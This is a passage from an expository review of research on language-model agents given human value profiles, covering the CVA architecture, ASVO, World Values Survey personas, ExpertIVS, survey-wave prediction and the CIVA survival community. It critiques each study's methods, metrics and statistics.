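In the methods described so far, the language model turns values into actions. But in the Context-Value-Action architecture, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the language model only proposes actions, and a separate component trained on human behaviour chooses among them. The training data come from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, an app that records the places people visit. An automated tool infers ten value scores for each user, each from −1 to 1.

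1. The researchers train Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce what a user wrote or did, given the situation and the user's values.
2. The model writes several alternatives for each situation. Further training makes it favour those most similar to the user's real behaviour.
3. A second, smaller model, called the verifier, learns to score an action. It uses the situation to decide how heavily to weigh each value, then combines the result with the proposed action. For a better action *A*₁ and a worse one *A*₂, training minimises −log *σ*(*s*(*A*₁) − *s*(*A*₂)), where *s* is the score and *σ* converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.
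4. When the agent has to act, the language model proposes several actions and the verifier picks the one with the highest score.

The profile therefore remains a list of numbers until the choice, and the weights show which values the verifier attended to. But "better" in step 3 means closer in wording to what the user wrote, so the verifier can score well by recognising a user's style, even if the action has little to do with the user's values.

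On users it hadn't seen in training, the full system correctly predicted 47 per cent of star ratings and 32 per cent of the kinds of place people visited next. GPT-4o-mini, role-playing without any training, achieved 35 and 5 per cent. The same Qwen model after step 1, a fairer comparison, achieved 43 and 23 per cent. But the full system correctly predicted the sentiment of only 36 per cent of reviews, slightly below the 38 per cent achieved by two untrained agents.

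The study also found that reasoning about values can make a population less varied. In each round, GPT-4o-mini proposed two new actions, rated them and the current one for consistency with the user's values, and kept the most consistent. Without these rounds, the spread of stimulation scores across simulated users was 70 per cent of the real spread. After eight rounds it was 19 per cent. The selection rule probably explains some of this drop, because eight rounds leave the most consistent of 17 candidates, which will tend to be extreme even if the model's reasoning is sound.

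The full architecture came within about 1 per cent of the real spread, averaged over the ten values. Large errors on individual values can cancel out in that average. Plain role-playing's average spread was also within about 10 per cent of the real one, but its spread was 251 per cent of the real one for achievement and 25 per cent for benevolence. The published results don't list the ten values separately for the full architecture.

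### Desires and concern for others in ASVO

ASVO (Autonomous Social Value-Oriented agents), the system by Lin and colleagues, gives each agent changing desires as well as a fixed range for its social value orientation angle. Each agent has eight desires, such as comfort, with a current and an expected level from 0 to 10. A step proceeds as follows:

1. The agent observes the scene, and the language model updates its desires after its last action.
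2. The model estimates the desires of the other agents, including those it can't see.
3. The program calculates satisfaction *S* for the agent and for the others, as the average of current minus expected levels, plus a constant *δ* that keeps the result positive. It limits each difference to between −4 and 4.
4. It calculates the angle *θ* = arctan(*S*_other / *S*_self).
5. The model proposes several activities and predicts their effects. The agent takes the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within the range for its type, for example altruistic or competitive.

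Suppose that R1's desires are on average one point below their expected levels and its neighbour's are one point above. If *δ* is 5, the satisfactions are 4 and 6 and the angle is 56.3°. If *δ* is 10, the satisfactions are 9 and 11 and the angle is 50.7°. The choice of *δ* alone can therefore affect how altruistic R1 appears.

This angle also differs from the one that Murphy and colleagues measure with sliders, which reflects how a person divides money. ASVO's angle reflects who is currently more satisfied, so if R1's neighbour has a lucky harvest, R1's angle rises even though R1 has done nothing kind. Because both satisfactions are positive, the angle always lies between 0° and 90°, whereas competitive people have negative angles on the sliders. ASVO therefore can't use the angle to represent an agent that would accept a loss to make someone else worse off.

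Lin and colleagues placed the agents in simulated schools, workplaces and families and had four language models rate their behaviour. ASVO received the highest average ratings in all three settings. In the school, for example, it scored 4.80 for naturalness, compared with 4.36 for the best alternative. The same four models generated the behaviour, so the ratings may reflect a standard of naturalness that the models share. The angles stayed within their assigned ranges, as step 5 is designed to ensure.

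The agents' cooperation rate is more informative because the rule doesn't set it directly. Altruistic agents cooperated in 15 per cent of their actions in a two-person dormitory and 56 per cent during a class election. For prosocial agents, the figures were 22 and 28 per cent. Since altruistic agents cooperated less than prosocial ones in the dormitory, a designer can't assume that a higher assigned angle always produces more cooperation.

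### When other values change too

Raising one value usually changes others, so *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) treats values as causally related. With activation steering, some of this change occurs because the vectors for different values point in partly similar directions. If the vectors for security and conformity have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one unit of security also moves the activations half a unit towards conformity.

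Some apparent spillover comes only from the scoring. If a prompt raises R1's raw security score by one point and leaves the other nine values unchanged, then after centring, security rises by 0.9 and each of the others falls by 0.1. Schwartz's theory predicts that conformity and tradition will rise with security, while stimulation and self-direction will fall by more than 0.1. If stimulation rose instead, the designer would have failed to control the agent as intended.

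Even a predicted change can be an error, depending on what the designer assigned. If the designer only instructed R1 to value security, we would expect conformity to rise too, as it would in a typical person. But many people care about safety without caring much about rules, and R1's full profile sets conformity at 3.5. A rise to 4.5 is therefore an error, even if it fits the circle.

The same distinction applies to harmful behaviour. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) cites earlier research on the unintended harms of value-aligned models, a subject Choi and colleagues studied in 2025. The theory can explain why a model steered towards power breaks more ethical rules in a game, since power conflicts with concern for others. The greater compliance that Han and colleagues found is a different kind of problem, because it occurred with prompts for all ten values and is unrelated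 to what any of them means.

If only the benevolent agents receive a value prompt, any difference between them and the rest of the village includes the effect of having a value prompt at all. A designer can partly correct for this by giving the other agents an equally long prompt about a different value, which would cancel most of the effect that all such prompts share. The other value would still have effects of its own, so it is best to try several.

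## Agents built from World Values Survey respondents

A designer who wants a simulated village to resemble a real population can copy its agents' value profiles from survey respondents instead of inventing them. The World Values Survey suits this purpose because it records each respondent's opinions along with their age, work, income and religion. Atif and colleagues turned about 1,200 respondents from the survey's seventh wave into agents and had them discuss practical issues such as water limits and retirement ages. By a strict standard, more than half of the agents didn't express the values in their prompts.

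### From a survey row to a talking agent

One invented respondent is a 58-year-old farm worker in rural Brazil. God is very important in her life, she is very proud of her country, and she thinks abortion is never justifiable. She is happy and has signed petitions, but she distrusts most people and cares more about stable prices than free speech.

The farm worker must pass two filters before she can be sampled as an agent. Atif and colleagues first dropped respondents with gaps in their background information, which left about 50,000 of roughly 90,000. This makes people who prefer not to discuss their circumstances less likely to become agents. They then dropped the urban or rural part of a country if that part had fewer than 50 respondents left, and sampled at random from the rest. The table shows the remaining steps for the farm worker.

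| Step | What the agent gets | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | The ten indicators behind the cultural map | Her other opinions, for instance on migration or science |
| Reducing them to two axes | "Traditional", and a medium level between survival and self-expression | Her happiness, petitions and distrust, which offset one another |
| Writing a biography | About 100 words on her age, family, schooling, work, income and religion | Any link between her life and her opinions |
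| Choosing a communication style | One of four styles, drawn at random | The way she really argues, which the survey doesn't record |
| Keeping a memory | A summary of each conversation and its estimated effect on her values | Most of what she and others said |

Some steps also add details to the respondent's profile. GPT-4o invents a name for her and adds English to the languages she speaks. The communication style combines high or low persuasiveness with high or low receptiveness to other views, so the agent may become a forceful debater even if the respondent avoids arguments.

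Rosa's agent then joins a social-media group for farm and low-skilled workers, where it and an agent from another culture privately discuss a claim, such as that a minimum price for crops would give farmers economic security. At each turn, the backbone model estimates the other agent's values, rates how convincing that agent's position is, and decides whether to adapt, maintain or defend its own. It then considers whether to re-examine Rosa's values and writes a reply of up to 30 words. The simulation produced 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, each about ten turns long, and agents took part in about six conversations on average.

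### More unfaithful than unstable

Atif and colleagues measure value faithfulness on an agent's first two conversations, before it has built up much memory. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, gives the agent one of five labels on each axis. On one axis, the labels are strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular and strongly secular. Under the strict rule, an agent with assigned traditional values is faithful only if its label is leaning or strongly traditional. The lenient rule also accepts "balanced". Value drift is a difference between the judge's rating of the first two conversations and its rating of the whole history.

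| Backbone model | Faithful (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drift (strict) | Drift (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Fluent conversation does not show that an agent is faithful to its profile. Gemini's agents varied in their conversational moves, such as disagreeing or asking for an opinion, about as much as the speakers in a set of human dialogues did, but fewer than half of the agents expressed their assigned profile.

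The strongest predictor of unfaithfulness was a persuasive communication style. It multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by 5.04 for GPT-4o and by about 3.3 for the other two models. At GPT-4o's ratio, if 40 per cent of agents with the comparison style were unfaithful, 77 per cent of the persuasive ones would be. The styles had no basis in the survey, and Atif and colleagues assigned them at random, so differences between respondents can't explain the effect. The researchers suspect that an instruction to persuade steers the model towards the most effective or acceptable argument, whether or not it fits the persona.

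The failures also changed the make-up of the population. The table compares the assigned profiles with the judge's final ratings.

| Profile | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Medium on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The most common shift was from Rosa's combination (traditional, and medium on the other axis) to traditional and survival. This shift occurred in 12.8 per cent of all agents with GPT-4o, 20.5 per cent with Gemini and 21.2 per cent with Gemma. Some rare combinations, such as secular and survival, also became more common.

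Atif and colleagues' drift figures are evidence against their claim that repeated interactions distorted the population. With Gemma, the traditional-survival group grew by 28.9 percentage points, but only 6.4 per cent of agents drifted, so most of the growth must have been visible in the first two conversations.

### What the judge may be measuring

Rosa's medium level came from answers about topics such as trust and petitions, which are unlikely to come up in a discussion of crop prices. The judge's prompt describes survival values as economic and physical security, stability and avoidance of risk, which a farmer defending a minimum price would talk about. A label of "leaning survival" may therefore reflect the topic more than the speaker's values. Most of the other topics also concern jobs, benefits or costs, so the same effect could explain why all three models moved in the same direction.

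One could test this by having real respondents discuss the same claims and giving their conversations to the same judge. If the judge also placed half of them in the wrong category, the low faithfulness would be due to the measurement. Atif and colleagues compared their agents with human speakers only for style and content, so we can't tell from their results whether the model ignores its profile or the conversation doesn't reveal it.

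The judge's ratings are also uncertain. Two people labelled 40 conversations, and their agreement with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The judge agreed much more closely with one of them (0.67) than with the other (0.35). GPT-5.2, the other candidate for judge, reached only 0.10. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare drift.

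But the design favours that contrast. The whole history includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of it. Suppose that an agent has *n* conversations, that its average position is *a* in the first two and *b* in the rest, and that the judge weighs every conversation equally. The measured change is then

(2*a* + (*n* − 2)*b*)/*n* − *a* = (1 − 2/*n*)(*b* − *a*).

With six conversations, this is two thirds of the real change. Suppose an agent starts at −1 (leaning traditional) and averages −0.3 afterwards, which rounds to 0 (balanced). Its average over all six conversations is −0.53, which still rounds to −1, so the judge would record no drift. The judge may give later conversations more weight, because it is also prompted to give the agent's current orientation. However, it rates both periods in a single reply, which probably makes the two ratings more alike.

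The agents' prompt also discourages drift. It includes the persona's values at every turn, along with a statement that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change. Atif and colleagues point out that low drift matches the stability of human values in long-term studies, but an agent that follows the prompt would show the same stability even if it were otherwise unlike people.

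### Removing the biography

Atif and colleagues reran the simulation with 82 agents whose personas had no demographic information, to see whether personal details interfere with the assigned values. Strict faithfulness was 71 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.3 per cent for Gemini and 39 per cent for Gemma. Strict drift was slightly higher than before, at 3.7, 4.9 and 8.5 per cent respectively, but these figures amount to only three, four and seven of the 82 agents.

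These results help to settle how the strict rule treats agents like Rosa, who have an assigned medium level. The rule counts "balanced" as a deviation. If that applied to these agents too, only agents with a clear direction on both axes could be faithful. The 82 agents covered all nine combinations of levels, and the published shares fit ten agents in each of eight combinations and two in the rarest, secular and survival. Only 32 of the 82, or 39 per cent, would then have a clear direction on both axes, yet GPT-4o reached 71 per cent. So either "balanced" counts as correct for a medium level, or an agent can pass by matching on one axis.

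Medium agents did fail much more often in the main simulation. For Gemini, the odds of being unfaithful were about 29 times as high for a medium level as for an assigned survival orientation. Part of the reason may be that agents have to take a position on the claim under discussion, and "medium" doesn't give them one to argue for.

The comparison with the main simulation probably overstates the effect of removing the biographies, because the two groups of agents had different values. About 27 per cent of the 82 agents had secular values, which were rare among the original 1,200, and secular agents were much more likely to be faithful. Running the same 82 agents with and without biographies would have avoided this problem. With a group of this size, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction. The increases for GPT-4o (26.8 points) and Gemini (23.7 points) are well outside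 that margin, but Gemma's increase (6.9 points) is within it.

### Interpreting the answers before writing the persona

A word or two about values may have too little effect alongside a 100-word biography. *ExpertIVS* uses 14 language-model experts to give the model far more information about the respondent's opinions. Each expert is a prompt that tells Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a specialist, such as a criminologist for security or a sociologist of religion, and fill in fixed fields. The security expert describes the person's main worries, precautions and willingness to trade freedom for safety. One of the 14 experts covers the respondent's background. The joined summaries become the agent's prompt.

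The researchers tested the system on 480 respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. When the agents filled in the same survey, they reproduced 90.78 per cent of the respondents' answers, ranging from 78.49 per cent for economic values to 98.85 per cent for corruption. Since the summaries came from those same answers, this figure measures how much information survives the rewriting, not how well an agent predicts a person. The scoring is also generous, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same answer, as it does 7 and 10 on a ten-point scale.

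A life-story method called Anthology reproduced only 69.2 per cent of answers, which suggests that a story preserves fewer answers than a structured summary does. However, that figure comes from 60 respondents, while the new system's figure is an average over all 480.

In a harder test, the researchers removed one area of values from the profile and asked the agent to infer the missing answers from the rest. Accuracy was 57.4 per cent, against 52.1 per cent for a profile that listed the person's answers as plain statements. The improvement was 13.7 percentage points in Britain, 11.1 in the United States and 9.0 in Germany, but only 1.3 in China, 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. The researchers suggest that summaries help most where people's values are more varied and conflicting. Alternatively, the model may have learned more about which opinions go together in Western countries than elsewhere.

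Even 57.4 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing the most common answer in each person's country would be right. The agents did better on topics where people in a country gave similar answers, so this rule might do well too.

Biographies mattered less here. Removing them lowered accuracy from 90.78 to 90.54 per cent when the agent had a full profile, and from 57.4 to 54.8 per cent when one area was missing, so background details helped a little with questions the profile didn't answer. This needn't contradict the results of Atif and colleagues, whose agents had a whole biography but only two brief value labels.

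The system's developers also ran debates in which eight agents and a model without a persona argued for 40 rounds. When debating whether to accept newcomers into one's community, the agents averaged 92.08 out of 100 for agreement with their profiles, compared with 88.25 for Anthology and 81.28 for the list of statements. On whether art should serve local values, the scores were 84.38, 77.19 and 74.75.

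These scores average the ratings of two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which differed considerably. In the debate about newcomers, Gemini scored the new system clearly above Anthology for agreement with the profile (96.83 against 90.00), while GPT-5.2 scored them almost equally (87.33 against 86.50). For speaking in a style that suits the person's age and class, Gemini scored the new system higher (63.65 against 16.88), while GPT-5.2 scored Anthology higher (66.50 against 36.62). Three human raters preferred the new system's agents, but they compared them only with those based on the list of statements. A high score means that the agent argued in line with its written profile, and nobody asked the eight respondents what they would have said.

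### Predicting the next survey wave

Atif and colleagues let values change through conversation. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to predict how the values of real groups change between waves of the survey. The survey questions new people each time, so they followed groups of people who shared the same sex, age range, education and income, with 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States. A group's value on a question is its most common answer.

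They trained five open models to predict survey answers from 2011 or 2012 using answers given about five years earlier, then tested them on answers from 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China. A more elaborate version adds news. For each question, it picks the three events that best match the value behind the question and has a model write a short analysis of how they might affect people's answers. The table gives the best result in each country, from 0 to 100, for questions that appeared in all three waves. Near misses on ten-point questions receive partial credit.

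| Information in the prompt | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only, no training | 59.80 | 54.12 |
| Background and previous answer, with training | 71.17 | 76.07 |
| Background, previous answer and events, with training | 81.80 | 80.24 |

The version in the first row isn't given the group's previous answer, so the large gains over it may come partly from copying that answer. If a group's most common answer stayed the same on 80 per cent of single-choice questions, a program that always copied the previous answer would score 80 on them without a language model. Pi and colleagues report no such baseline. Their test on questions missing from the training data doesn't rule out copying, because the prompt still includes the group's answer from the previous wave.

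The events affected the predictions. Without training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.26 for China with no events, 72.19 with matched events and 49.61 with three random ones. But the models are years newer than the surveys they predict, so the analysis of an event from 2015 may draw on pretraining data about later public opinion. A forecast of the next wave wouldn't have that advantage.

Using the most common answer also makes some changes look larger than they are and hides others. A group that moves from 51 to 49 per cent agreement changes its answer, but one that moves from 51 to 95 per cent doesn't. This matters most in small groups. Pi and colleagues identify young American women with middle education and high income as the US group whose values changed most, but that group had only 7 members in one wave and 18 in the next. The Chinese group that changed most, young men with middle education and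 income, had 217 members and then 129, so its change is less likely to be due to sampling chance.

### Which claims about people the agents can support

If a simulation's agents start talking with a different mix of values from the survey respondents, the simulation can't show what share of Brazilian farm workers would support water limits. Adding more agents wouldn't help, because the errors run in the same direction. Low drift in such a simulation also doesn't support a claim that people's values withstand disagreement.

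Comparisons between groups are also risky. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) put 31 questions to two small open models, with and without a persona based on a real American respondent's background. Llama 2 13B matched the respondent's exact answer 37.0 per cent of the time without a persona and 36.6 per cent with one. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 39.1 and 39.8 per cent. Random guessing would have matched 27.3 per cent of the time. With Llama, personas raised accuracy for people on low incomes from 34.7 to 36.6 per cent and lowered it for those on medium incomes from 37.9 to 36.7 per cent. A difference between simulated income groups could therefore come partly from uneven errors.

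Larger models may make better use of a respondent's background, but background alone may also be a weak predictor of a person's values. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend also running every study without personas and checking the results for each question and group. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) applies a similar standard, comparing the answers of a persona, such as a Chinese Buddhist, with the real answers of that subgroup.

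The agents can better support conditional claims, such as that agents who express traditional values in conversation give way less often than others when challenged. To test such a claim, the researcher has to group agents by the values they express, not by those in their prompts. Discarding the unfaithful agents would remove most of the moderates and leave a more polarised village than the survey describes. The researcher could replace them with other moderates who pass the check, provided that the judge can recognise a moderate. Even then, the result is a hypothesis about people like Rosa, which a study of real farm workers would have to test.

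## A community in which one value is changed at a time

Agents copied from survey respondents differ in age, work, religion and opinions all at once, so it is hard to tell which of their values affects a result. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in CIVA, the community where R1 works and decides whether to share its resources. They gave agents the same short text about one of Schwartz's ten values, changed nothing else, and recorded how many agents survived.

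### How the community works

The main experiments start with 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, and three factories. Each resident begins with 7 to 9 units of resources and must consume about one unit a day, so it can live for roughly a week without earning anything. A simulation lasts up to 50 or 100 days.

Each day has four phases, in the same order as R1's example: perception, communication, action and update. Residents write private notes of up to 50 words in the perception phase, and their messages can be up to 20 words long. They see only the last three days' summaries, so an older favour or attack affects them only if they keep mentioning it.

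| Action | What happens | Direct effect on the population |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | The resident keeps its factory or moves to another | None |
| Explore | It pays one unit to learn about factories, residents and events | None |
| Raise | It pays to create a new resident and later receives part of that resident's wages | One more |
| Idle | It does nothing but still earns its wage | None |
| Gift | It gives resources to another resident | None |
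| Attack | If it succeeds, it takes everything the victim has and the victim dies; if it fails, nothing happens | One fewer |
| Merge | It proposes that its factory absorb another, and workers can pay to support or oppose this | None |

A resident must choose one of the first four actions each day and may add a gift, an attack or a merger proposal. The chance that an attack succeeds is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the attacker's resources minus the victim's. This gives 50 per cent if the two have equal resources and 88 per cent if the attacker has two more units.

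Each factory has a maximum output, called its capacity, and the three capacities add up to 25 units a day. The share of its capacity that a factory with *n* workers produces is

*η*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))),

and the workers divide the output equally. Six workers therefore produce half of the factory's capacity.

These formulas imply that the starting community can't feed itself. If 25 workers spread evenly over three equal factories, each factory has 8.33 workers and runs at 66.8 per cent of capacity. Together they produce about 16.7 units, while the residents need about 25. If one factory absorbs the other two and all 25 residents work there, it runs at 99.7 per cent and produces about 24.9 units. A single merger isn't enough, because the two remaining factories produce at most about 22 units, however the workers are divided between them.

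The residents start with about 200 units in total and fall short by 8.3 units a day, so they could last 24 days if they shared everything. After that, some would die unless the community had merged its factories.

### What the rules reward

Zhang and colleagues summarise each simulation with the normalised area under the population curve (nAUP):

nAUP = (1/*T*) Σ *N*ₜ/*N*₀.

Here *T* is the number of days, *N*ₜ is the number of residents alive on day *t*, and *N*₀ is the number at the start. If all 25 residents are alive for the first 25 days and 10 are alive for the remaining 25, nAUP is (25 × 1 + 25 × 0.4)/50 = 0.7. If all 25 live through day 35 of 50 and then die, nAUP is also 0.7, so a community that shrinks can get the same score as one that dies out.

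The rules give some values an advantage on this measure. An attacker loses nothing if the attack fails, and if both residents have 8 units, an attack gains 4 units on average, about six days' wages before any merger. A self-interested resident therefore has a strong reason to attack, at least if it doesn't expect revenge, and each success lowers nAUP. Any value that discourages attacks will tend to raise nAUP, and benevolence is an obvious candidate. Gifts probably matter less, because they move resources without producing any, although they can save a resident that is about to starve.

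An attack lowers nAUP, but raising a new resident increases it at once, even if the community can't feed the newcomer for long. A value that makes residents cautious about newcomers will therefore look harmful even if everyone already in the community is doing well.

The factories also make residents rivals. Zhang and colleagues chose the formula so that workers would need to gather in sufficient numbers but avoid overcrowding. Each additional worker raises total output, but each worker's share falls unless a merger increases the factory's capacity. In a factory with a capacity of 8.33 units, a lone worker earns 1.52 units a day, six workers earn 0.69 each and nine earn 0.66 each.

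Zhang and colleagues reply that CIVA is a deliberate stress test and that its conditions are the same whichever value they change. But benevolence may matter so much in CIVA mainly because agents lose nothing by attacking. Testing this would require a second environment, such as one where agents lose resources when their attacks fail.

### From a theory of disasters to four indicators

Zhang and colleagues added four measures based on Community Resilience Theory because headcounts don't measure whether a community is fair or cooperative. *Community Resilience as a Metaphor, Theory, Set of Capacities, and Strategy* (Norris, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) defines resilience as a process that links a community's resources to its recovery and adaptation after a disturbance. The resources help if they are hard to destroy, easy to replace or quick to access.

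Researchers normally apply the theory to real emergencies. *Understanding community resilience during the drinking water contamination event on Oahu, Hawaii*, for instance, uses it to study a community after a petroleum leak in 2021. The theory groups resources into four capacities, and CIVA has one indicator for each. The descriptions of economic development and community competence follow *Measuring the resilience of health systems in low- and middle-income countries* and *Private companies and community collaboration*.

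| Capacity | What it covers in the theory | Indicator in CIVA |
|---|---|---|
| Economic development | The level, equality and diversity of resources | Equality of residents' resources (1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality) |
| Social capital | Support, participation and bonds between people | Cooperative acts as a share of all cooperative acts and betrayals |
| Information and communication | Reliable information and shared accounts of events | Share of residents in the largest group whose members can all reach each other through chains of messages |
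| Community competence | Collective action, joint decisions and empowerment | Output per resident |

The indicators are much narrower than the capacities they are meant to measure. Residents who spread false rumours can score as well on communication as residents who tell the truth. If only one resident survives, equality and communication both reach their maximum of 1, because there are no other residents to be unequal to or out of contact with.

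Output per resident is an even more misleading measure of competence, because it can rise when residents die. With workers spread evenly over three equal factories, it is 0.67 for 24 residents and 1.52 for three. Zhang and colleagues report that emphasising power raised this indicator, while emphasising benevolence lowered it from 1.3 to 1.2. They interpret the drop as a loss of productivity, but the same drop could occur if more residents survived, without anyone working less effectively.

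Norris and colleagues also limit their theory to disasters that start suddenly and end, and exclude war and chronic hazards. In CIVA, resources are scarce from the first day, and no separate disaster follows for the community to recover from. Norris and colleagues judge recovery by health, daily functioning and quality of life, and warn that stability can be a sign of poor resilience, so a steady population is weak evidence of resilience in their sense.

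### Raising and removing a value

For each value, GPT-4o wrote one prompt that emphasises it and one that removes it. The table summarises the prompts for the values with the largest effects.

| Value | Emphasised | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Care for people close to you and support them | Be indifferent to others' needs and pursue your own advantage |
| Security | Protect family, community and society, and minimise risks | Treat chaos as an opportunity, and don't put safety before exploration |
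| Power | Seek control and dominance, because strength determines respect and survival | Value equality and fairness, and avoid hierarchy |
| Tradition | Respect heritage and established customs | Prefer innovation, reform and untested ideas |
| Stimulation | Seek adventure, change and risk | Value security, predictability and a calm life |

The "removed" prompts also introduce other values. The one for benevolence tells agents to be selfish, and the one for power describes much of universalism. The prompt that removes stimulation explicitly tells agents to value security, and the one that removes security is much like a prompt for stimulation. So if a community collapses after the researchers remove security, we can't tell whether it lacked caution or sought too much risk.

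Some words in the prompts match words in the rules. Every resident reads in the general instructions that cash increases its "strength", defined as a better chance of winning attacks. An agent told that strength determines survival can easily conclude that it should collect cash and attack. Similarly, "exploration" is close to the name of an action that costs more than a typical day's wage before any merger. Agents without security might spend too much on exploring because of that word, which has little to do with what security means to people.

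The shared prompt puts the value text under the heading "Role" and includes an order, in capital letters, not to act out of character, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the agents have no personas and play no explicit roles. An agent told that it disregards others' well-being may therefore attack only because it is playing that role.

Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts by giving GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Medium the 57-item PVQ and 40 questions from ValueBench. They define effectiveness as the change in the target value's score in the intended direction, divided by the range of the scale. For example, removing benevolence lowered GPT-4o's PVQ score from 5.48 to 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 6, an effectiveness of (5.48 − 1.21)/5 = 0.85. Emphasising it raised the score only to 5.93, an effectiveness of 0.09.

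The average effectiveness across values and directions was between 0.38 and 0.49, depending on the model and test. This is close to the maximum of 0.5. The average can't be higher because the rise above the original score and the fall below it can't add up to more than the whole scale.

However, the high figure may mainly show that the models recognised the value they had just read about. GPT-4o's initial benevolence score was also so high that the PVQ can barely detect whether the prompt made the model kinder.

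Zhang and colleagues also checked whether changing one value moved related values in the directions predicted by the correlations in Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data. For example, when benevolence rises, universalism should rise and power should fall. Their consistency score, the share of related values that moved as predicted, ranged from 0.47 to 0.51. They call this high, but about half would move as predicted if the other values rose or fell at random.

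This seems to contradict Rozen and colleagues, who found that naming one value changed the others roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts. One possible reason is that they used centred scores, while the consistency score compares raw changes with correlations from centred human answers. If a prompt lowers all of an agent's answers, raw scores can hide the change in its priorities. Either way, the check doesn't support the claim that the prompts preserved the human structure of values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting can't guarantee that only one value changes.

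### Collapse, booms and tipping points

When all 25 residents received the same prompt, removing benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, while emphasising either helped the community survive. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition led to a brief boom, after which the population levelled off.

The result for tradition fits the way nAUP rewards newcomers. In one published episode, a resident told to value tradition gave a gift to maintain a tie and decided to focus on the community's strength instead of exploring or raising new residents. Emphasising tradition also raised the indicators for cooperation (from 0.9 to 1.0) and equality (from 0.5 to 0.7). Zhang and colleagues count tradition among the values that put the community at risk, but someone who cared more about fairness than growth could draw the opposite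 conclusion from the same simulations.

Zhang and colleagues then varied value prevalence, the share of residents with a given prompt, for benevolence, tradition and power. They tested prevalences of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. nAUP was generally higher when more residents had benevolence or fewer had tradition. In the main text, nAUP changes abruptly when about 25 per cent of residents have benevolence removed or about 75 per cent have power emphasised. The researchers interpret these changes as tipping points, at which a small increase in prevalence has a disproportionate effect.

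The exact thresholds are doubtful. According to the appendix, the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition occur at about 50 per cent, while for power, nAUP approaches zero at about 50 per cent but the abrupt change is often closer to 75 per cent. The experiment used only five levels, spaced 25 percentage points apart, so it couldn't locate a threshold precisely even if chance had no effect on the results.

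Prevalence is the probability that a resident receives the prompt. Chance probably had a large effect on the results, because each prevalence level had only three simulations, each starting with 15 residents. If the program drew each resident's prompt independently at 25 per cent prevalence, an average of 3.75 residents would receive it, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. One simulation could easily have two residents with the prompt (13 per cent) and another six (40 per cent). These differences might explain an apparent jump between two levels.

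More simulations would have been affordable, since all 312 in the study cost about $3,700 at GPT-4o's standard prices, or about $12 each. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), which studies altruistic and selfish agents that share a resource, uses ten simulations per condition for its language-model agents and 100 for its simpler rule-based ones.

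The evidence is stronger for the direction of benevolence's effect than for its tipping point. In a larger community with 100 starting residents and a maximum output of 100 units, emphasising benevolence again supported growth, and removing it led to decline. Each condition also had three simulations, but the result agrees with those from the smaller communities.

### How close the community is to collapse

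A community can have a steady population and still be close to collapse. To estimate how close, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average daily change in population at each population size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the population tends to grow when it is between 7 and 24 and shrink otherwise. It then has a stable equilibrium at 24, which it returns to after a small change, and an unstable one at 7, below which the community will probably die out. The distance between them, 17, is how many residents the community can lose from its stable level before it is likely to collapse.

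The estimates come from simulations with between 3 and 33 starting residents, half of whom had the value prompt on average.

| Condition | Distance between equilibria | Correlation between one day's population and the next |
|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence removed | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power removed | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition removed | 21.4 | 0.958 |

Removing benevolence therefore made the community much more fragile. On average, losing about six residents from the stable level would have been enough to start a decline, compared with 19 without a value prompt.

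The last column comes from a second test. Systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from disturbances, so their states on consecutive days are more similar. The correlations support the same ranking as the distances. But they aren't independent confirmation, because they come from the same simulations, and they are all close to 1 because a population seldom changes much in a day.

Both tests treat all communities of the same size alike. A community of twelve that has just merged its factories and saved resources may be about to grow, while one that has spent everything may be about to starve. The average change for a population of twelve combines both cases. Zhang and colleagues describe their equilibria as an empirical summary of the simulations, not a mathematical proof that such equilibria exist.

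Removing the value of power made the community more fragile, although emphasising it also kept the population low. Schwartz's theory alone doesn't predict both results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that residents who rejected power enforced equality so strongly that they had less incentive to expand. In one episode, a resident gave away a unit to support equality and resolved to watch for hierarchy.

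The wording of the merger rules suggests a more specific explanation. When residents decide whether to fund a merger, the prompt uses the term "workplace conquest" and labels the two factories "attacker" and "defender". Residents told to avoid domination have good reason to refuse, even though a community of 25 can meet its daily needs only by merging. Describing the same procedure as a plan to combine two factories would test this explanation. If residents who reject power merged their factories and survived under that description, the original result would have depended more on the word "conquest" than on power as a human value.

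### Betrayal, flattery and cooperation

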